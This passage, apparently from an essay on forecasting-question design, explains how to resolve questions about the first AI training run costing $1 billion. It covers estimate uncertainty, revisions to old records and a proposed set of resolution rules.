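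Under the RAND Forecasting Initiative's rules, if an estimate shows that a model qualified some months ago, the question resolves as of the model's publication date, and forecasts made after that date don't count. If a model from before the question opened turns out to have taken 10^27 FLOP, the organisers void the question. This is fair to forecasters, but it means that a revision to an old record can cancel two years of forecasts. The rules don't cover revisions made after the question has resolved. The simplest remedy is to set a date for reading the estimates and ignore later changes.

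### A better version of the question

Uncertain estimates are a particular problem for questions about the "first" or "largest" run, because the first estimate to exceed the threshold is often too high. Suppose ten runs each cost $500 million, and outsiders estimate each cost to within a factor of three, with 90% confidence. Each estimate has about a 15% chance of exceeding $1 billion. If the errors are independent, there is about an 80% chance that at least one estimate will, and the question would then resolve as yes even though every run cost half the required amount. Requiring an estimate to show at least an 80% chance that the run cost $1 billion or more reduces the risk of a false yes to about 25%.

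A sound question has to fix the quantity, the phases of training that count, the price basis and year, the source, and the treatment of uncertain estimates. The opening question could become:

> On what date will a developer first release an AI model whose final training run cost at least $1 billion to rent, in 2026 US dollars?

These rules would go with it:

- **Quantity and price:** The cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the average transaction price for that type of chip in the month training began. The organisers convert it to 2026 dollars with the US consumer price index. Salaries and data don't count.
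- **Phases:** Pretraining and post-training count, including the time chips spend generating attempts during reinforcement learning. Experiments and abandoned runs don't. If the model starts from an earlier model's parameters, the chip-hours that produced those parameters count as well.
- **Source:** The developer's published chip-hours come first, then Epoch AI's estimate.
- **Uncertainty:** An outside estimate is enough only if it gives at least an 80% chance that the cost reached $1 billion.
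- **Deadline:** The question covers models released by the end of 2030. The organisers use the evidence available on 30 June 2031 and ignore later revisions.

At $540 million, the run on 100,000 chips would leave this question open. GPT-6 Astra's run might too, because its chip-hours are secret and estimates of its rental cost fall on both sides of $1 billion. A forecasting site could get an earlier answer by accepting Epoch AI's central estimate, whatever its confidence label, but the question would then be when someone will first estimate that a run cost $1 billion.
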